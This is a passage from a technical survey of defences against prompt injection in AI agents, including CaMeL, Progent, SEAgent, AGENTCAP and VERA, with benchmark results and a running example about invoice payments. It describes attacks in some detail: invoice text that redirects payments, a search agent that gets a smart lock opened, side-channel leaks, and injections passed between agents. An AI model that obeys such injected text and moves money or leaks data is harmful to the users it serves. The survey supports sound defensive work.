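An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. If it does both in one session, it can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this by recording the types of action agents have already taken in a session and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

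The scope of an agent's authority is $S = (R, A, D, X)$, where $R$, $A$ and $D$ are the resources, action types and classes of data the agent may use, and $X$ is the set of forbidden pairs of action types. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegator's scope with the one for the recipient's role. The new scope keeps only the resources, action types and classes of data that both scopes allow, and it forbids every pair that either forbids, so delegation can't add permissions or remove forbidden pairs. A sub-agent also inherits spending limits, including what earlier agents have already used up. Muruaga proves from this that the resources a compromised agent could affect never increase from one delegation to the next.

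A second theorem covers combinations of actions. If $X$ contains, for every prohibited outcome, at least one pair of action types which that outcome requires, then no sequence of approved actions can produce a prohibited outcome. To produce one, the agents would have to complete a pair in $X$, but the software refuses whichever action comes second because the first is already in the record.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

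- The list of forbidden pairs is complete.
- The software considers requests one at a time. Otherwise, one sub-agent could read a document while another sends an email, and neither check would see the other action.
- The list stays fixed during the session.

Some leaks take more than two steps. An agent could read a document, copy the contents into a new file and send that file to a colleague, without completing any forbidden pair of actions. The system therefore also supports forbidden sequences of three or more action types.

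Muruaga tested the design on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two sets of prompt injection attacks. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so those results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the injection.

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
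| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Data theft and unauthorized transfers, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Direct harm remained common because it often takes only one permitted action with harmful details, and the system doesn't check details such as the payee. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with the task declared at the start.

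The assumption that the list is complete matters in practice. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the success rate for data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also read a document in one session and send it in another, because the record covers only the current session.

The defence also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points with simulated human approvals. In a comparable test, Progent, which checks tool calls against hand-written rules, also stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks. So the benchmark results don't show that tracking combinations works better than good rules for individual calls.

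This approach fits Maria's task poorly. Forbidding "read invoice" together with "make payment" would stop the fraud, but also every legitimate invoice payment. A declared task can exempt a pair that it needs, but exempting this pair would remove the protection. A more useful rule would allow payments to known suppliers after the agent has read an invoice and forbid only payments to new accounts.

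### Revoking one delegation without stopping the others

Maria may want to withdraw authority before it expires. With macaroons, the bank can delete the root key, but this disables every token derived from it, including Maria's own. The bank can also keep a list of revoked tokens or require fresh evidence from another service with each request. Prakash's protocol mostly relies on tokens that last less than an hour. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker revokes a token along with everything derived from it.

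Revocation gets harder when several agents share a helper. Suppose the company authorizes both Maria's invoice assistant and a payroll assistant to use the same payment agent, which uses a receipt agent. If Maria withdraws her assistant's delegation, shutting down the payment agent and the receipt agent would also stop payroll.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph $G$. Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point. Revoking the delegation $e$ should then remove authority from exactly these agents:

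$$T(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

These are the agents whose chains of authority all included $e$. In the example, the set is empty because the payment agent and the receipt agent are still authorized through payroll.

Software that handles several revocations separately can miss agents that should lose their authority. Suppose the company withdraws both assistants' delegations to the payment agent. If the software calculates the effect of each withdrawal alone, the other delegation still supports the payment agent, so neither calculation removes anything. But with both delegations gone, the payment agent and the receipt agent should lose their authority. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs with shared agents, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

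They also replayed 1,960 revocations in LangGraph workflows. Removing the recipient and everything below it was correct in 35.7% of cases. Following the delegations only within one organization's systems was correct in 49.0%, because it missed agents elsewhere that depended on the revoked delegation. The team designed these workflows, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. But components with several parents do occur in practice. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from other developers' applications, 31 had at least one.

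In VERA, both sides sign each delegation, so another company can check the result without asking a central service. The formula applies only when any single chain of authority is enough. A different formula would be needed if the company required both Maria and her manager to authorize the payment agent, because withdrawing either approval should then stop the agent.

VERA also doesn't deliver the news of a revocation. If an agent makes $v$ requests per minute, a service may rely on an old approval for $L$ minutes, and the news takes $d$ minutes to arrive, the agent may still complete about

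$$v(L + d)$$

requests. At one request per minute, with a ten-minute approval and a two-minute delay, that is 12 requests.

### After the request has left

Even instant revocation may come too late. If Maria notices the fraud a minute after the bank accepts the payment order, revoking the assistant's token will prevent further orders but won't cancel that one. As Zhou and Zhang point out, stopping a submitted request requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. Maria would have to ask the bank to cancel the payment, if it still can.

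If the connection fails before the bank replies, the company may not know whether the payment went through. Revocation stops the assistant from trying again, but someone still has to ask the bank what happened to the original order. Until the bank answers, the company should treat the money as possibly spent. A restarted agent might also reword the order or use a different tool, so the bank might not recognize the second order as a duplicate.

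A bank may be able to refund a payment, but nobody can take back a confidential document once the recipient has read it. Revoking an agent's access to a mailbox prevents further reading, but the agent can still use whatever it has already copied unless other software restricts that use.

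## CaMeL, which tracks where data came from before a tool is called

Information-flow control restricts what software may do with data it has already read. The software labels each piece of data, keeps the labels attached as it copies and combines the data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to agents in a system named CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years, and called the paper an exception.

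### Two models, an interpreter and labels

CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant between two language models. One model plans and never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text and can't act. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL turns this into a working system:

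1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program for the task, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs.
2. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and returns a value, such as an amount. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps tool results in variables whose contents the planning model doesn't see.
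4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they travel with data and don't serve as credentials, as macaroons do.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool examines the arguments and their labels.

If the policy objects, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

A value computed from two others needs a label that reflects both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a general rule. Let $W$ be the set of people who may have written a value and $R$ the set who may read it. The combined value then has the label

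$$(W_1 \cup W_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2).$$

Suppose Maria's assistant combines an invoice, which the supplier wrote and both companies are allowed to read, with a budget note that Maria wrote for her own department. The result may contain text from either author, and only Maria's department is allowed to read it. A policy can then stop the assistant from emailing it to the supplier.

### Following the account number to the payment

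For Maria's request to pay September's invoices under 500 euros, the planning model might write:

```python
for invoice in read_invoices(month="September"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
    if bill.amount < 500:
        send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

Suppose first that the hidden text in the invoice is an instruction to email the company's bank statements to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but that model has no email tool and the program has no line that sends email, so the attack fails even without a check of the labels.

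The attack on the payment is harder to stop because the program already contains a payment call:

1. The invoice tool returns the 420-euro invoice, and the interpreter labels the text as coming from outside the company.
2. The hidden text leads the quarantined model to return the fraudster's account number. The interpreter gives this number the invoice's label, because the model derived it from the invoice.
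3. The amount is below 500 euros, so the program reaches the payment call.
4. The payment policy examines the account number and finds that it came from the invoice.

A strict policy would accept account numbers only from Maria. It would block the fraud, but also every other payment in this program, since all the numbers come from invoices. A more practical policy would allow accounts the company already pays and require Maria's confirmation for any others, including the fraudster's.

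### What the guarantee covers and depends on

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information can determine the agent's plan. Data from a tool can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch or a call. The policies also guarantee that a call runs only if its arguments and labels satisfy the rule for that tool. Without policies, CaMeL would guarantee only control-flow integrity, and the account number in the example would reach the bank.

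The first guarantee doesn't require the quarantined model to resist prompt injection. Together, though, the guarantees depend on several other things:

- The user, the planning model and the tools' code must be trustworthy, an assumption that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states for this whole family of designs.
- The tool descriptions must be trustworthy too, because the planning model reads them.
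- Somebody must label the data sources correctly and write adequate policies.
- The interpreter must carry the labels along without mistakes.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that attackers can exploit trust in the user's request by tricking employees into pasting in a harmful prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the tools need clear meanings. A system can check a payment to a given account against a policy, but it can't check a click at a given screen position without knowing what is there.

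CaMeL also came without a mathematical proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat program Slack. It has 97 user tasks and about 35 attacker goals. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads, and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attack.

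Tallam and Miller cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. According to Garby and colleagues, the original evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as obeying the attacker. In the other, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case CaMeL's designers considered outside the threats they meant to stop.

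Other teams have measured lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. The adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while the system the paper proposes completed 59.

Garby and colleagues reran the banking part with policy checks on and off. They ran each of 16 tasks three times without an attack and paired each task with nine attacks. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the last column covers only those that did.

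| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Few attacks remained because, in 97 of the 144 pairings, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, and a fixed plan generally stops such attacks by itself.

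In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named, so the file's author could choose the calls even though the program never changed.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how much text GPT-4o processed on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output as an agent without a defence.

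### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it regardless of the data. Sending someone the three latest emails is such a task. Reading the emails and setting up a meeting if one of them requests it is data dependent. CaMeL can handle the second task if the planning model writes a branch for a meeting request in advance. But it can't handle a request like "do what the auditor's email asks" unless it lets the email's author choose among tools.

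AgentDojo has few tasks of this kind, though researchers disagree on how many. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count 6 of 97 that require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues give percentages for data-dependent tasks that work out to about 20 tasks.

Li and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which all 60 tasks require new planning and contain at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily errands, and take seven steps on average. Without a defence, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks when nobody was attacking. With CaMeL, they completed none, and none of the 560 attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but checks departures from it during the task, they completed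 30% to 37%, and about 1% to 3% of the attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to its fixed plan. That is plausible, since they designed every task to defeat a fixed plan, but a score of exactly zero may overstate the problem. CaMeL also needs preparation for each set of tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results, because the planning model writes code to process outputs that it never sees. *AutoDojo* (2026) did not test CaMeL on these tasks because that would have required writing extensive policies for them.

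One reply to the objection is to write much larger plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo plans, and about half of each plan never ran. On the OSWorld benchmark, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This approach works when the planning model can predict what might appear, but not when the steps to follow are written in an untrusted document.

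Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead plans one step at a time. It hides a tool result from the planning model only if the result is less trusted or more secret than what the model has already seen. To learn about hidden data, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For the meeting request, it can ask whether any of the emails requests a meeting and allow only a yes or no. Fides records this restriction in the label, and a policy may then let the answer influence the next step because an attacker controls only one bit. The risk is small for a calendar entry, but a false "yes" to "has the manager approved this invoice?" could release a payment.

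In the AgentDojo tests, which didn't use restricted answers, Fides with GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings. An ordinary agent completed 42% under policy checks and 84% without them. The checks stopped every real attack on both systems. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With the stronger o1 model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent under policy checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

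### Writing policies and asking for approval

CaMeL requires someone to write a policy for each tool as a short Python function. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, and recommend a shared policy language that auditors can read. *SPA* (2026) argues that detailed labels allow more precise rules than a simple division into trusted and untrusted, but that the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

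The policies also check one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no language for rules about a whole run, especially rules that something must eventually happen. Maria's company could forbid payments to unknown accounts, but it would have no natural way to require the assistant to eventually tell her about every payment.

When a policy is too strict, the usual solution is to ask the user, which can lead to the prompt fatigue described earlier. Tallam and Miller propose matching the checks to three levels of risk. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check of its source. Changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if an argument is untrusted, and irreversible actions would need full checks and approval with more than one authentication factor. They haven't tested this scheme with CaMeL. Payments would be in the highest level,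 so Maria would have to approve every invoice, even from suppliers the company has paid for years.

### Leaks that the labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it, through what security engineers call a side channel. If a program requests a web page once for every unpaid invoice, the website's owner can count the requests and learn how many invoices are unpaid. Tallam and Miller list similar leaks through error messages and timing.

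Garby and colleagues found a leak in the way CaMeL labels values. This program, adapted from their example, reveals whether a secret bank balance exceeds 10,000 euros:

```python
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is 50,000, the first condition is true, and the interpreter labels `small` as secret. It then skips the line that would change `rich`, so it never labels `rich` as secret, and the email goes out. If the balance is 5,000, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent. So the outsider can learn the answer by seeing whether an email arrives.

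An attacker can't simply dictate this program, because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's text. But a guarantee should hold for whatever program the model writes. CaMeL's retries also make such leaks worse. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write a new one, and the label tracking doesn't cover this loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that the interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text.

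Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value has a label and every step of a program carries the labels forward. Its main theorem, in simplified form, says that secrets don't affect what an outsider sees. Let $x$ be the public input, $s$ and $s'$ two possible secrets, and $o$ what the outsider observes. Leaving aside programs that may never finish,

$$P(o \mid x, s) = P(o \mid x, s').$$

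The rule uses probabilities because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The theorem also covers untrusted data if "secret" is replaced with "untrusted". Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof describes the actual interpreter that calls the language model. Somebody still has to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

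The test agent Randori avoids CaMeL's untracked loop by trying its program on artificial data until the program works, and only then running it on real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

Suppose Maria's assistant and the payment agent both run CaMeL. The assistant reads the invoice safely, then sends the payment agent a message that says "Pay this bill" followed by text from the invoice. The payment agent takes the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model treats the hidden text as a trusted instruction.

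Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this attack on a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and without policies. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained hidden text with an instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third received the hidden text as part of its instructions and wrote a program that also sent the email.

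Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planning model sees the instruction and the names of the variables, but not their contents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels travel with the variables. For Maria's payment, the message might look like this:

```python
payment_agent(
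    message="Pay the given amount to the given account.",
    variables={"amount": bill.amount, "account": bill.account}
)
```

The payment agent can still apply a policy to the account number, because the label shows that it came from an invoice.

The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, although stronger attacks might have succeeded.

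This protection lowered the agents' completion rates. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, or by less than one for the strongest two. Some tasks failed because an agent returned data for a slightly different machine or period than the one requested, and the plan continued with the wrong data. Maria's assistant could fail in the same way if it asked for September's invoices and received August's.

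Multi-CaMeL assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. It doesn't cover agents that contact each other as equals, as Maria's and Tom's do under SAGA.

### False data in a valid plan

An attacker who can't change the plan can still supply false data to it. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this branch steering. Their agent's plan included closing any cookie banner on a web page. The team put a fake banner in an advertisement, and the agent followed its plan, clicked the banner and was taken to a website the attacker controlled. Maria's assistant would have the same weakness if its plan were to pay any invoice marked "approved", since the supplier could write that word on the invoice.

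LLMbda lets a program accept an untrusted value through an explicit "endorse" command, which the planning model writes before it reads any untrusted data. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't make secret data public. But a false account number still passes the payment tool's check once it is endorsed. With Randori, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed. Garby and colleagues could block this attack by removing the endorse command, but the agent then completed ordinary tasks in only 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with one model, and in 26 instead of 31 with another.

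Maria's request is nearly the same task. The planning model would have good reason to endorse account numbers from invoices, since the assistant can't pay a new supplier otherwise. An auditor could later find the exact line that did so. But the label records only that the number came from the invoice, which would also be true of an honest supplier's number. To catch the fraud before the payment, someone at the company would have to check the number against a source that the invoice's author doesn't control, for example by calling the supplier on a number already in the company's records.

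## Permission escalation and checks on each tool call

Whatever misleads an agent, the harm occurs when it calls a tool, so several systems check every call. They differ mainly in where their rules come from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) presents one such system, SEAgent, based on a strict definition of permission escalation. Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request $q$. An agent escalates its permissions if it takes any action $a \notin T_q$. Actions include messages to other agents and tool calls with all their arguments, so paying the right amount to the wrong account counts as escalation.

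Nobody knows $T_q$ in advance. For Maria's request, $T_q$ includes payments to honest suppliers whose account numbers she has never seen. So a system that has to approve or block a payment before the money leaves needs rules that approximate $T_q$.

### An agent that opens a door it has no key to

Ji and colleagues classify escalation by the route the attacker takes:

- A malicious user gives the agent a harmful instruction.
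- A tool result contains injected text.
- An attacker plants text in a database that the agent searches for background information.
- One agent's message leads another agent to misuse its tools.
- An untrusted agent from a third party calls a tool that the task doesn't need.

Their main demonstration takes place in a smart home. A user installs a web search agent from an outside developer. The agent can search but can't open doors, which another agent controls. The developer has hidden a line in the search agent's instructions that makes it ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The agents run on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that sends every message to all agents at once. When the user searches for something, the lock agent receives the unlock request and opens the door.

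This is a confused deputy attack in which the lock agent plays the role of Hardy's compiler. An attacker who can't get an agent installed can put the same request on a web page that a legitimate search agent will read. Ji and colleagues also got the attack to work on the standard version of AutoGen and on a framework in which agents message each other individually.

A related attack targeted CaMeL. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access, using the ID in a recent message, but injected text in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's. CaMeL's plan stayed the same, but the agent gave the attacker access instead of the daughter.

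### Rules about the path to a tool

SEAgent records each request as a graph whose nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases. An arrow shows that information passed from one node to another. In the smart home, the graph contains the path from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool.

Every tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases have labels too. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them. Four rules then block certain paths:

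- Output from an untrusted external tool may not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Highly sensitive personal data may not lead to an email.
- Content from an untrusted database may not lead to any action above low sensitivity.
- An untrusted agent may not cause any action above low sensitivity, whether directly or through other agents.

The last rule stops the attack on the door, because the search agent is untrusted and unlocking is highly sensitive.

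Security engineers call this mandatory access control, meaning that the rules bind all agents regardless of their developers' wishes or their instructions. However, when a SEAgent rule requires the user's decision, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default would deny it.

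SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context after each request. Otherwise, a web search made for one request could block a harmless action in a later one. When a new request needs earlier information, a memory component restores it along with the arrows that show where it came from.

SEAgent blocks all of Maria's payments if the company labels the invoice tool external and untrusted, but lets the fraudulent payment through if the company labels it trusted. The rule language can also match patterns in arguments, so the company could write a rule about payees, but none of the four basic rules does this.

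With SEAgent, none of the attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded. Without a defence, between 7% and 80% succeeded, depending on the type of attack. On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. The evidence for the smart lock comes from a single case, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents.

The SEAgent paper tested usability on tasks from the API-Bank benchmark by counting how many tool calls matched the expected ones. In a version that put each task into a single request, SEAgent scored higher than an unprotected agent on tasks with one tool (74.7% against 70.3%) and lower on tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). With the memory component on, it scored 50.0% on two-tool tasks, against 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Because the attack tests used different tasks, these results don't show how much ordinary AgentDojo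 work the rules would have blocked.

SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in the single-request version, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues would fix this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would let an attacker reach the same health records through an edited article. A separate test with teams of agents ran without labels or rules, so it can't show whether the rules interfere with legitimate teamwork.

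### Progent's rules for tool names and arguments

A rule has to check the payee to block the fraudulent payment without blocking the others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

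A policy for Maria's request could look like this, with invented account numbers and slightly simplified notation:

```text
allow read_invoices when { month == "2026-09" }
allow send_payment  when { account in ["DE-1001", "FR-2002"],
                           amount < 500 }
```

Suppose the assistant first proposes this call:

```text
send_payment(account="FR-2002", amount=310)
```

The second rule covers the tool, the account is in the list and 310 is below 500, so Progent allows the payment. Then the assistant reads the fraudulent invoice and proposes another:

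```text
send_payment(account="LT-9009", amount=420)
```

The amount is acceptable, but the account isn't on the list. No other rule covers payments, so Progent blocks the call. It returns the reason to the assistant with an instruction to continue the user's task, so the assistant still pays the remaining invoices. No language model takes part in either decision. But because the policy checks each call separately, it would allow the 310-euro payment five times in a row.

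A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. That protects the policy from injection, but the policy can still omit limits the user didn't state, as can the policies that South and colleagues would generate. Maria's request doesn't mention payees, so the model might allow payments to any account.

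The company can add fixed rules that Progent applies to every task and checks before the model's rules. It should write them as prohibitions, such as forbidding payments to accounts outside the supplier list, because Progent also stops checking when a fixed rule allows a call. If the company allowed all payments to known suppliers, Progent would never check the 500-euro limit in Maria's own policy.

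### Approval for wider permissions

Agents often discover what they need only during the task, so Progent lets a model propose changes to the policy. The model first decides whether a change might be needed, without seeing the latest tool result. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, then compares the two. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

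$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the hidden text causes the model to add "LT-9009" to the list, the solver detects that $P'$ allows a call that $P$ didn't, and Progent can prompt Maria for approval. An agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls what the policy-writing model proposes.

The comparison shows only that the new policy is narrower, and a narrower policy can still be wrong. Suppose the first policy allowed payments to any account. After reading the fraudulent invoice, the model could propose restricting payments to "LT-9009". This narrows the policy, so Progent would apply the change without asking anyone, and the fraudster would become the only permitted payee.

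Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling approvals on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a user would see few requests. The last row assumes a reviewer who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients and rejects every malicious address. Maria would find that hard, because a fraudster's account number looks like any other.

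On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Text written to mislead the policy-writing model raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo only slightly. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent can't stop an attacker who only influences a choice among permitted options. They report that the agents kept completing their ordinary tasks, but another team later reran the test and found that they completed substantially fewer.

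### AGENTCAP's permission for a single request

That rerun appears in *AGENTCAP*, whose limits on delegation came up earlier. Its main idea is to keep authority away from the agent until the moment of each call. A payment would go through these steps:

1. The assistant proposes the payment and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay bill".
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the request.
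3. If every check succeeds, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action, resource and intent. The sample banking policy makes a payment token valid for 30 seconds and one use.
4. A gateway in front of the payment tool verifies the token and forwards the call.

The engine makes seven checks in the second step:

- AGENTCAP has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as the payee, don't come only from untrusted sources.
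- The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any permission that the policy requires first, such as one to read the balance.
- The new permission doesn't complete a forbidden combination.

The declared intent only prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for. It offers little protection by itself, because a hijacked model can declare "pay bill" for a fraudulent bill.

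The check on the payee matters much more. AGENTCAP records which sources each value came from. It rejects an account number that appears only in untrusted text, but accepts the same number if a trusted source also contains it. If the company marks its supplier records as trusted and the assistant has read them, AGENTCAP allows payments to known suppliers and blocks the payment to the fraudster. CaMeL's labels would still mark the number as coming from the invoice, so CaMeL would need a separate policy that looks the number up. AGENTCAP's token has no payee field, so the surrounding software must make sure the payment it sends is the one the engine approved.

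The trust score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, including any refused request, multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap to 1. After three anomalies the score is about 0.27 and AGENTCAP suspends the agent. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so a single refusal, which lowers the score to 0.56, would block them. The agent would need 79 normal results to recover, since

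$$1 - 0.44 \times 0.99^{79} \approx 0.801.$$

A fraudster who can't steal money could therefore stop the company's payments by sending a few suspicious invoices. The paper tested 23 settings for the score and found that none blocked the legitimate request in each trial, but it doesn't examine this kind of sabotage.

### Static and empirical tests of AGENTCAP

AGENTCAP also examines a policy before anyone uses it. Its analyser lists which permissions an agent could hold at the same time and checks whether the company's normal workflows remain possible. For a customer service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found that no agent could have access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. It also found that no agent could delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. The analyser can't detect a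 source wrongly marked as trusted.

The attack tests used the same policy for both models on each benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AGENTCAP | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AGENTCAP | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% | −7.2 points |
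| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 74.1% and 69.9% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 73.0% and 69.9% | −2.0 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either aimed only at the agent's written answer or exploited gaps in the policy, such as an argument not marked as protected. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, so its zeros are probably due partly to the model as well as to the authorization checks. An attacker who adapted to the policy might do better, but the paper leaves such attackers to future work.

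The rerun of Progent used GPT-4o and the same 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, including the two attacks that Shi and colleagues had left out. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed fewer tasks. Without an attack, Progent completed 68.0% and AGENTCAP 78.4%; with one, Progent completed 59.6% and AGENTCAP 74.9%. Progent's generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

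This is the fairest comparison available between these systems, but they got their policies differently. AGENTCAP's developers wrote a policy for each part of the benchmark after reading its tools and user tasks, though they finalized the policies before the test. Progent's model wrote a new policy for every request. A company without the resources to write careful policies by hand may not get AGENTCAP's results.

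### When the rules are wrong

A check that involves no language model enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. What goes wrong depends on how the system got the rule:

| System | Source of the rules | A call that no rule covers | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
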